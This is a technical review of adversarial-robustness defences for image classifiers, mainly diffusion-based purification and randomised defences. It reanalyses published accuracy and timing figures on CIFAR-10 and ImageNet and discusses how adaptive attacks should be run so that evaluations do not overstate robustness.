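| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 94.78% | 89.02 ± 0.21% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.075 | 96.36% | 92.68 ± 0.56% | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 76.52% | 67.79 ± 0.43% | 8.7 |

These losses are estimates, because the borrowed control accuracies may come from different checkpoints than the defended classifiers. On ImageNet, the diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the classifier usually takes 224 by 224. A proper control would therefore resize the images in the same way but skip the purification.

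Nie and colleagues state that they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and robust accuracy on 512 images. The published ± values make the claim about clean accuracy doubtful. If ± means the standard deviation between runs, fresh noise on 50,000 images cannot produce a value above about 0.21 points at an accuracy near 68%. The reported values for three ImageNet classifiers are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.62. With only a few runs, the spread can exceed that limit by chance, but three such results suggest a much smaller sample.

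With 512 images, the standard error near 68% is 2.1 points. The ImageNet loss could then be anywhere from about 5 to 13 points.

The same uncertainty affects the robust accuracies. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 40.93%, while the best static ResNet-50 in the comparison scored 37.89%. The difference is about 16 images out of 512. By McNemar's test, this difference is significant only if the two systems disagree on fewer than 12% of the images, and two separately trained networks could easily disagree on more. The CIFAR-10 advantage of 5.4 points over a static WideResNet-28-10 is more reliable, since it would remain significant with disagreement on up to 38% of images.

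The 512 images also seem slightly easier than the full benchmark. When Nie and colleagues ran the static models on them, ten of eleven CIFAR-10 models scored higher under the ℓ∞ attack than on the full RobustBench benchmark, and the average gap was 1.2 points. All four ImageNet models scored higher, by an average of 1.6 points. DiffPure's robust accuracy might therefore be a point or two lower on all images.

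### Reconciling the ImageNet timings

Papers seem to disagree about how slow DiffPure is. *DRIFT* reports 17.07 seconds per ImageNet image at a noising time of 0.15, *AMRM-Pure* reports 81.54 seconds with a batch size of 32, and *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.13 seconds.

| Source | GPU | Images | Denoising steps | Time | Per image and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | V100 | 1 | 150 | 17.14 s | 0.114 s |
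| *DRIFT* | Not stated | 1 | 150 | 17.07 s | 0.114 s |
| Nguyen and colleagues | H100 | 1 | 100 | 4.13 s | 0.041 s |
| *AMRM-Pure* | A40 | 32 | 150, if it used the original setting | 81.54 s | 0.017 s |

The first two rows probably come from one measurement. *DRIFT* seems to list Nie and colleagues' original V100 times with the classifier's time subtracted. Nie and colleagues timed the ResNet-50 alone at 0.062 seconds, and subtracting this from their three ImageNet times gives 5.52, 11.07 and 17.08 seconds. The times in *DRIFT* are 5.52, 11.06 and 17.07 seconds.

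*AMRM-Pure* does not say whether its 81.54 seconds on ImageNet covers the whole batch of 32 or each image, but its CIFAR-10 time of 12.39 seconds makes the whole batch far more likely. Nie and colleagues needed 10.56 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image at a noising time of 0.1. If 12.39 seconds covered a batch, the A40 processed 32 small images in about the time the V100 took for one, which is plausible because a single small image leaves most of a GPU idle. If it covered each image, the batch would have taken 396 seconds and batching would have saved no time. The ImageNet figure is therefore probably 2.55 seconds per image.

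The A40 processed about 0.39 images per second, but anyone with an image in that batch would wait 81.54 seconds, nearly five times as long as for a single image on the V100. The newer result therefore does not show that DiffPure has become almost seven times faster.

Batch size also explains why ImageNet looks much slower than CIFAR-10 in one paper and hardly slower in another. Larger images add much delay only when the GPU has little spare capacity. For single images on the V100, one denoising step took about 0.10 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on ImageNet. In batches of 32, the ImageNet run took 6.6 times as long as the CIFAR-10 run.

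Nie and colleagues also report that DiffPure takes 276 times as long as the ResNet-50 alone. That ratio depends on a classifier time of 0.062 seconds, which is slow for a ResNet-50. Lao and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds on an older GPU, and with that as the base, DiffPure would take about 2,400 times as long as the classifier. The added time, here 17.08 seconds, is therefore the better figure to quote, as it is for other defences that run a separate network.

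At the A40's throughput, purifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 65 minutes, and the ImageNet validation set about 35 hours. Running time is therefore a weak reason to measure clean accuracy on a small subset, though *AMRM-Pure* uses 512 images for both its clean and robust results.

### The 0.4 milliseconds for DRIFT

DRIFT is a much lighter defence. It passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through the unchanged classifier. The designers trained the filters so that an attack on one tends not to work on the others. *DRIFT* reports a latency of 0.0004 seconds and memory use of 0.03 gigabytes, and claims a speedup of about 43,000 times over DiffPure at a noising time of 0.15.

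The memory figure almost certainly leaves out the classifier. A ResNet-50's parameters alone take up 0.1 gigabytes, more than three times the stated total, while a filter has fewer than 900 parameters. The latency probably leaves out the classifier too. By a direct count, one filter needs about 87 million operations for an ImageNet crop, or 1% of what the ResNet-50 needs. A time of 0.4 milliseconds per image is therefore plausible for the filter alone, but would be surprisingly fast for the filter and classifier together.

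A full prediction with DRIFT would take about 7.4 milliseconds, including the 7-millisecond classifier time from Lao and colleagues. Adding the same classifier time to DiffPure gives a speedup of about 2,300 times. With the slower 62-millisecond classifier from Nie and colleagues, the speedup is only 275 times. All these ratios combine timings from different machines, since *DRIFT* does not report a GPU or batch size. The filter clearly adds very little delay, but the factor of 43,000 compares only the pre-processing stages and leaves out the classifiers.

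The accuracy comparison has a similar problem. The DRIFT paper compares its clean accuracy of 84.66% with a ResNet-v2-50 to DiffPure's 67.79%, which Nie and colleagues measured on different images with a different ResNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only about 76% of the full validation set correctly, so the DRIFT images were probably easy.

The paper probably used few images, too. All 18 accuracies it gives for JPEG compression with this classifier match a whole number of images out of 189, and 84.66% is 160 out of 189. With a sample of that size, the standard error is 2.6 points. The main results also omit the undefended classifier's accuracy on the same images, so they don't show how much clean accuracy DRIFT loses.

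### Faster purifiers

The simplest way to speed up purification is to take fewer denoising steps. NADD, a defence from Nguyen and colleagues, uses a type of diffusion model that works with larger steps. It takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, compared with 100 steps and 4.13 seconds for DiffPure. NADD also adds more noise than DiffPure. To limit the loss of detail, it steers the result into a ring around the incoming image, close enough to preserve the content but not so close that it restores the attack.

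The advertised speedup of 47 times is relative to a slower defence by Lee and Kim, which adds noise in eight rounds with 620 denoising steps in total. That defence took 46.98 seconds, so the actual speedup is 43.5 times, and the speedup over DiffPure is 3.8 times. Step counts alone would have predicted these ratios badly, because each of Lee and Kim's steps took almost twice as long as one of DiffPure's on the same GPU.

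The abstract of *NADD* claims a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, but gives no clean accuracy. It also calls this result a record, even compared with adversarial training. RobustBench lists static models with robust accuracies of 49.46% to 59.68% at the same perturbation limit, so the record can hold only among a narrower group of classifiers.

DBLP goes further by using distillation, which trains a network to go almost directly from a noisy image to a clean one. Huang and colleagues train the network on images that contain both noise and an attack, with clean images as the target. The network works on a compressed version of the image and uses a map of the image's edges to help restore detail. Training uses a classifier to create the attacks, so DBLP is less independent of the classifier and the attack than DiffPure is.

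The reported inference time is about 0.2 seconds per image. The speedup depends on the baseline's batch size. The method is more than 50 times faster than a baseline of 10.56 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a V100, but only about twice as fast as DiffPure's 0.39 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in batches of 32.

*AMRM-Pure* replaces the purifier with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The autoencoder reconstructs attacked images poorly, so the defence adjusts the image in small gradient steps to reduce the reconstruction error. This makes it an optimising defence as well. A second version uses MaskDiT, which combines masking with a diffusion model.

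The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Both AMRM-Pure rows show versions with extra training against attacks. The times for DiffPure and AMRM-Pure are A40 batch times divided by 32.

| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy, base → defended | Robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16 | 96.36% → 92.50% | 42.20% | 0.39 s |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% → 90.09% | 45.15% | 0.37 s |
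| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% → 93.11% | 62.13% | 0.93 s |
| DBLP | WideResNet-70-16 | 96.36% → 94.8% | 58.4% | about 0.2 s |

The attack on the first three is PGD with 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. Huang and colleagues report the same DiffPure figures alongside their own, so they presumably used a comparable attack. The base accuracies for the WideResNet-28-10 again come from RobustBench.

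The masked autoencoder is fast, but it is less accurate than the slower MaskDiT version. On CIFAR-10, the MaskDiT version takes 2.4 times as long as DiffPure. On ImageNet, DiffPure takes 2.55 seconds per image, the MaskDiT version 1.95, and the masked autoencoder 0.86.

DBLP appears to lose the least clean accuracy, at 1.6 points, which would be eight images in the usual sample of about 500 for these papers. The clean accuracies of DiffPure and the MaskDiT version differ by three images out of 512 and come from different classifiers, so their order is not meaningful. The robust accuracies differ by much more than sampling error, but DBLP's is not always the highest. Under ℓ2 attacks it scores 59.4%, below DiffPure's 60.80%, although the paper prints 59.4% in bold as the best result.

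### How stronger attacks changed the results

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, randomness, and the memory needed to store every denoising step. The first two also hamper attacks on other defences. Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by solving a second equation backwards in time to obtain the gradients, which are accurate only if the numerical error stays small. Later attackers store some intermediate results and recompute the rest, which gives the exact gradients of the program that runs.

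Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends heavily on which of these attacks the evaluator uses.

| Attack on DiffPure | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack computed on the base model | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.58% |
| Square attack, without gradients | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.42% |
| Approximate gradients, averaged | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with gradients from the second equation | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% |
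| The same | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.3% |
| PGD with 200 steps, 20 runs per step and exact gradients | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.20% |

Lee and Kim proposed a better evaluation procedure for purifiers in 2023, and work from 2024 and 2025 added exact gradients. The last row comes from *AMRM-Pure*, which attributes the choice of attack to Li and colleagues (2025). Huang and colleagues list identical numbers, so both papers probably copied them from one experiment and do not independently confirm the result. The clean accuracy in that experiment, 92.50%, is close to what Nie and colleagues found at a noising time of 0.075. If the re-evaluation used less noise than the original ℓ∞ test, part of the 29-point drop may come from the lower noise rather than the attack. Sampling error on 512 images accounts for only about four points either way.

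*AMRM-Pure* avoids mismatched settings by testing each of its own defences against both AutoAttack with full gradients and the 200-step PGD attack. The masked autoencoder without extra training has almost the same robust accuracy under both, at 40.65% with AutoAttack and 40.53% with PGD. The MaskDiT version scores 64.97% with AutoAttack but only 50.57% with PGD. With extra training against attacks, it scores 75.83% and 62.13%. Evidently, full gradients alone do not make AutoAttack reliable against a purifier that uses diffusion.

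DRIFT shows the effect of averaging even more directly. Its main adaptive tests average the gradient over five random runs. On a ViT-B/16 at 4/255, robust accuracy was 57.62% with five runs, 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. Accuracy was still falling at twenty runs, so the five-run figure overstates that classifier's robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

These attacks require so much computation that they are tested on small samples of images. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step requires 4,000 complete purifications per image. At DiffPure's batch rate on CIFAR-10, the forward passes alone would take 26 minutes per image, or nine days for 512 images.

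The corrected figures make purification much less worthwhile against the usual ℓ∞ attack. With the WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points. At a robust accuracy of 71.3%, it classifies more images correctly than the undefended classifier once 5% of them are adversarial. At the corrected 42.20%, the threshold is 8%. The static Wang model with the same architecture is better than DiffPure on both clean accuracy (93.25%) and robust accuracy (70.69%), and it needs only one pass.

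The best remaining argument for purification is that it does not depend on knowing the attack in advance. Huang and colleagues list that static model at 8.48% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, and 28.98% under ℓ2 attacks. DiffPure scores 44.30% and 60.80%. If a defender expects only ℓ∞ attacks, DiffPure would add about 10 seconds per image and be less accurate than a static model. A defender who cannot predict the attack would face the same delay but get higher accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than this static model provides.

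## Checking that the extra cost buys robustness

The corrected results for DiffPure show how much the apparent benefit of a slow defence depends on the attack used to test it. The defence by Hwang and colleagues, which takes 40 times as long as its base model, is another example. Croce and colleagues first attacked the base model and passed the resulting images to the defended classifier. Robust accuracy was 56.0%, against 49.3% for the base model alone, so the defence seemed to add 6.7 points. A direct attack on the defended classifier instead showed the 5.5-point loss reported earlier.

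The robustness gain also depends on the perturbation limit. Averaging over 49 shifted copies, as Lao and colleagues do, raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small vision transformer under PGD by 21.3 points at a limit of 8/255. At 1/255, the same 49 passes raised accuracy by 14.0 points, from 48.09% to 62.08%. The extra computation per point of robustness is therefore interpretable only when the attacker and limit are stated.

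Mistakes in these tests usually make the defence look more robust than it is. If an attack fails for a technical reason, the image stays correctly classified and the evaluator counts it as robust. An attack can fail in more ways against a slow defence with many steps, so a careless evaluation overstates the robustness of the slowest defences the most.

### Attacking the whole defence

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker unaware of the defence. The main test should be a strong gradient attack on the complete system, from the input image to the final label. Croce and colleagues found that AutoPGD (APGD), a variant of PGD that sets its own step sizes, is reliable for this in most cases.

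Some defences contain steps without useful gradients, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real step in the forward pass and substitute a simpler one in the backward pass, a technique called BPDA. For example, if a cleaning step returns nearly the same image, the backward pass can skip it. The inventors of closed-loop control argued that attacking the whole defence was infeasible. At a limit of 2/255, the defence had a robust accuracy of 34.5% against images computed on the base model. PGD with BPDA reduced this to 9.5%, and APGD with BPDA to 5.6%.

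A randomised defence adds noise to each gradient the attack uses. Averaging over R independent draws shrinks this noise by a factor of √R, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. Carlini and colleagues suggest first attacking the defence with its random numbers fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Croce and colleagues tested the defence by Mao and colleagues this way and found robust accuracy of 56.4% with a fixed seed, compared with 58.4% with fresh randomness and 16 draws per step. The small difference suggests that the randomness did little to weaken the attack.

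A transfer attack computes adversarial images on another model and tests them on the defence. The base model is the natural source, but it shouldn't be the only one, because one of the nine defences resisted images from its own base model better than it resisted images from an unrelated adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the base model's gradients were misleading, and raised the number of restarts to 100.

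Black-box attacks such as Square and RayS need no gradients. They should succeed less often than white-box attacks, which can use more information, so a black-box attack that does better exposes a fault in the white-box one. The black-box attack also needs checking on the base model. In the published evaluation of the anti-adversary defence, label-only attacks left accuracy at 86.0% both with and without the defence, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, so the attacks had barely worked on either version. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised defences, so a failed black-box attack is weak evidence that such a defence is robust.

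A few quick tests can catch broken attacks. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a larger perturbation limit should never make the attack less successful. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so if a defence still does better than guessing, the test is flawed.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) adds a brute-force test for deterministic defences. The test chooses between one and six directions in which to change an image, tries a grid of points along them, and checks whether PGD finds the same weaknesses. The paper applies it to k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest features in a layer. Of the images that at least one search broke, the grid search broke 95%, while one run of PGD broke 63% and 20 runs broke 91%. On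 the undefended classifier, one run of PGD broke 92% and ten runs broke all of them. The defence made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but many still existed.

An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. For example, Lao and colleagues report 50.95% accuracy under their adaptive attack, but 49.78% under AutoAttack, which was not adapted to the defence. If both tests used the same images, robust accuracy is at most 49.78%, and the adaptive attack could have been stronger.

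### Why transferred AutoAttack images are often clean

Researchers often run AutoAttack on the base model, save its output and use those images to test the defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it cannot find an adversarial one or if the classifier was already wrong. If the base model has a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 54%, AutoAttack succeeds on 31% of the images and leaves the other 69% of the supposedly adversarial test set unchanged.

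This makes almost any defence look useful. The defence keeps most of the 54% because those images are unaltered, and it gains a little for each altered image it corrects. The altered images are often easy to correct because AutoAttack doesn't go on to increase the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one.

Croce and colleagues found the problem in three of the nine defences. The third column below uses the default output. For the fourth, they transferred the highest-loss image the attack found, even if it had not fooled the base model. The last column gives the lowest result from their attacks.

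| Defence by | Base model alone | Default output transferred | Highest-loss images transferred | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% |

With the default output, all three defences seem to add six to eight points. Transferring the highest-loss images removes the whole gain for the first defence and about half of it for the other two. An attack that takes the defence into account removes the remaining gain.

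The published results for the third defence were suspicious. Mao and colleagues reported higher accuracy under transferred AutoAttack (67.79%) than under ordinary PGD (64.64%), although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. An evaluator can detect the error directly by counting how many of the transferred images differ from the originals.

### Repeated attempts against a randomised defence

An attacker can submit the same image to a randomised defence until it makes a mistake. If the defence classifies the image correctly with probability p, and each attempt uses fresh random numbers, it answers correctly k times in a row with probability pᵏ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

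1 − pᵏ

If the defence classifies an image correctly 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 9.6% after ten independent attempts and 63.4% after 100. If it is correct 90% of the time, the chance is 65.1% after ten attempts.

Single-draw accuracy alone does not determine the effect on a whole test set, because pᵏ must be calculated for each image and then averaged. The three invented defences below all have a single-draw accuracy of 90%.

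| Chance of a correct answer | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of images, always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always right on 80%, right half the time on 20% | 90% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Right 90% of the time on every image | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.003% |

The evaluator therefore needs to run the defence many times on each image. Ten runs per image are enough to estimate the share of images that survive ten attempts, but they give little information about the share that would survive 100 attempts.

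Lucas and colleagues measured the effect for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, divided the answers into groups of n, and treated the majority vote in each group as one prediction. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that used the same n noise patterns every time. The two versions are equally accurate on average at the first attempt. With more attempts, the random version's accuracy fell while the deterministic version's stayed level. The gap appeared at every n they tried, including the n = 100 that Cohen and colleagues used.

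Averaging more copies reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the earlier two-class example, a classifier that was right on 60% of noisy copies was right in 84.6% of votes over 25 copies. An attacker with ten attempts would still get at least one wrong answer 81% of the time.

As described, the experiment resubmits ordinary test images, so the attacker needs no skill and no knowledge of the classifier. The deterministic version's advantage depends on the attacker sending exactly the same image each time. An attacker who makes small changes between attempts may eventually fool it too.

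### What happens without the randomness

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness makes these defences robust. They fixed the random noise in three of them and attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had about the same robust accuracy with five or more copies. A defence that adds noise and then improves the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, was almost equally robust in both versions.

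DiffPure's robust accuracy changed more. It was 88% with fresh noise, 67% when every prediction used the same noise, and 83% when predictions alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns in rotation, it returned to the level seen with fresh noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, because DiffPure keeps 76% of it with a single noise pattern. The randomness may have really protected the images behind the remaining 21-point drop, or it may only have disrupted the attack. The second explanation fits the result for three patterns, because an attacker could easily average the gradients over so few. The attack was also weak, since later tests of DiffPure with another classifier reduced robust accuracy to 42.20%. Lucas and colleagues also treat the starting noise as DiffPure's only random part, but the standard version adds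 noise during denoising too. If they left that noise random, the one-pattern version was not fully deterministic.

Fixing the noise is still a useful way to test a defence, because it makes attacks easier to debug. But a smoothed classifier with fixed, known noise loses its certificate, which relies on independent random samples.

### The case for randomness against attackers with few queries

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query-based black-box attacks, though larger steps can overcome small noise, as Qin and colleagues showed.

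The value of randomness therefore depends on how the attacker uses the queries. Suppose an operator blocks an account after five suspicious images. An attacker who needs thousands of queries to find a useful change will not get far, and resubmitting an image that the defence classifies correctly 99% of the time has only a 4.9% chance of producing an error in five attempts. If the operator cannot limit queries, the same image will probably produce an error within 69 attempts. An attacker who has already prepared a good image on a copy of the classifier needs far fewer, because the defence is less likely to classify that image correctly from the first attempt.

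Anyone testing a randomised defence should therefore state how many queries the attacker can use to build the image and how many times the attacker can submit the finished one. A defence may make the image hard to build but still fail when the attacker can submit it repeatedly.

### Does a slow attack count as a benefit?

A defence that slows down every prediction also slows down attacks on it. Croce and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage if the defence adds more computation for the attacker than for the defender. To test this, we need to compare the two increases.

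An averaging defence increases the computation for a prediction and for an attack step by about the same factor, because each step of a gradient attack runs the whole defence forwards and backwards. If the defence makes 49 passes instead of one, both need 49 times the network computation. Lao and colleagues report that an adaptive attack with 100 steps took only eight times as long, because the GPU could process many copies together. The attack still removed about a third of the apparent gain in robustness.

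The paper also counts the attack's memory use as an advantage of the defence, comparing 10.6 gigabytes for an attack on the defended model with 346 megabytes. The main text describes the smaller figure as the memory for an attack without the defence, while the appendix describes it as the memory for ordinary inference. The main text is more likely to be right, because ordinary inference took 158 megabytes without the defence and 650 with it.

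Needing 10.6 gigabytes of memory is not much of an obstacle, because it fits on an 11-gigabyte graphics card and an attacker can avoid using most of it. The attacker first runs all 49 copies without storing the intermediate results, which gives the averaged features and the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The attacker then reruns the copies one at a time, sends that gradient back through each, and adds up the results. Apart from rounding, the total is the same gradient the attacker would get by storing everything. This reduces the memory needed to roughly that of a single copy, but adds one forward pass per copy, or between a third and a half more computation.

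Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, aim to make attacks slow. They train a small network to move an image in the opposite direction from an attack, towards a lower loss, and use it to guide a diffusion purifier. A second version runs two connected diffusion paths, one of them on a recoloured copy of the image. The table compares this version with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The times are for attacking one image.

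| Attack | DiffPure, time | DiffPure, robust accuracy | Two paths, time | Two paths, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over random draws | 593 s | 80.92% | 6,881 s | 81.25% |
| PGD, averaged over random draws | 3,633 s | 46.88% | 22,722 s | 53.12% |
| DiffAttack | Not given | 46.88% | 20,397 s | 93.75% |

In the first row, the attack took almost 12 times as long, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.33 points, far less than the reported spread of about 3.5. In the second row, the percentages match 30 and 34 correct answers out of 64, so the gain may come from four images.

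The 93.75% in the last row should not count as robustness. Yeh and colleagues present it as a merit of their defence, but they also explain that DiffAttack computes gradients along only one of the two paths, which means the attack fails the first check in this section. They acknowledge that their approximate gradients may lead to overestimates of robustness.

They also timed purification and attack together in a smaller test on four images.

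| | Purification | Attack | Attack ÷ purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35.2 s | 2,509 s | 71 |
| Two paths | 72.8 s | 7,517 s | 103 |
| Increase | 2.1× | 3.0× | 1.4× |

Here the second path slows the attacker more than the defender, though the times for the two-path version varied widely between runs. The attack took three times as long as the one on DiffPure, whereas a similar attack in the other table took almost 12 times as long. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

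A higher ratio still doesn't make the defence economical, because the defender runs the second path on every image, while attackers do the extra computation only for images that need a new attack. The second path adds 37.6 seconds to each purification and 5,008 seconds to each attack. Attackers therefore do more extra computation in total than the defender only if more than 0.75% of all incoming images are newly computed adversarial examples. Attackers can also reuse a successful image or transfer one from the base model, and neither takes longer when the defence is slower.

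### Real limits and unfinished evaluations

A slow attack is often a bigger problem for the evaluator than for the attacker. At 22,722 seconds per image, testing 512 images takes about 135 days on one GPU set-up like the one Yeh and colleagues used, while an attacker who wants to get one picture past a filter needs 6.3 hours. If the evaluator stops after a tenth of the planned steps, the defence will look more robust than it is against an attacker who can run all of them.

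Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Any limit on the attacker's budget therefore needs a reason specific to the application. For example, the operator may cap queries, the attacker may have to alter each frame of a live video within a fraction of a second, or a successful attack may be worth less than the computing time costs. If such a reason applies, the evaluator should put the limit in the threat model before testing and give attackers the same budget against the base model and the static alternatives. Attackers must be able to use that budget on the most effective method, including transfer attacks that need little computation.

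Without such a reason, an evaluation that ran out of computing time is unfinished. Its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the part of the attack that wasn't run is not evidence that the defence is robust. The paper should state how much of the planned attack was completed.

### Matching the attack effort

A comparison between defences is fair only if the attacks try equally hard. For gradient attacks, the effort per image is roughly

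steps × restarts × random draws per step

The number of gradient computations an attack makes through the whole defence is its steps multiplied by its restarts and its draws per step. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence by Yoon and colleagues with 10 steps and 200 draws, or 2,000 gradient computations. Their adaptive attack on hedge defence used 50 steps, five restarts and four draws, or 1,000. The split between steps and draws also matters, because a deterministic defence needs no repeated draws, while a very noisy one may need hundreds before extra steps help. For black-box attacks, the equivalent measure is the number of queries.

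Giving every attack the same computing time is usually wrong because it favours slower defences. If every attack could run for one hour per image, the PGD attack in the table above would almost finish against DiffPure but complete only 16% of its steps against the two-path defence. It is better to set the same minimum numbers of steps, restarts, draws and queries for every defence, continue each attack until the results stop changing, and report the computing time separately. Equal time is appropriate only when the threat model includes a time limit.

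Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack has finished by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it breaks more images. The evaluator should do the same for restarts, draws and queries, since an attack with too few draws may look finished when only the steps are doubled. The defence by Hwang and colleagues had a robust accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, of 62.0% against transferred images and 29.1% against a direct attack. A longer direct attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts lowered the 29.1% to 25.0%, so the shorter one had not finished. The defence still beat its base model, which scored 10.5%, but Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training.

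For a slow defence, the evaluator can run the longer attack on a random sample of the images that survived the shorter one. If it breaks none of 100, it would probably break fewer than 3% of all the survivors. If it breaks ten, the main test needs a stronger attack.

For a randomised defence, the evaluator should estimate each attack's success rate from many random draws that were not used to create the adversarial image. Running the defence once per attack and counting any error as a success mixes the strength of the attacks with the effect of repeated attempts. For example, if an image is correctly classified 98% of the time under each of nine attacks, it fails this test with a probability of 16.6%, even though no attack works more than 2% of the time. The attack with the highest success rate gives the single-draw result for that image. That rate should be measured again on a second set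 of draws, because the highest measured rate may be partly due to luck.
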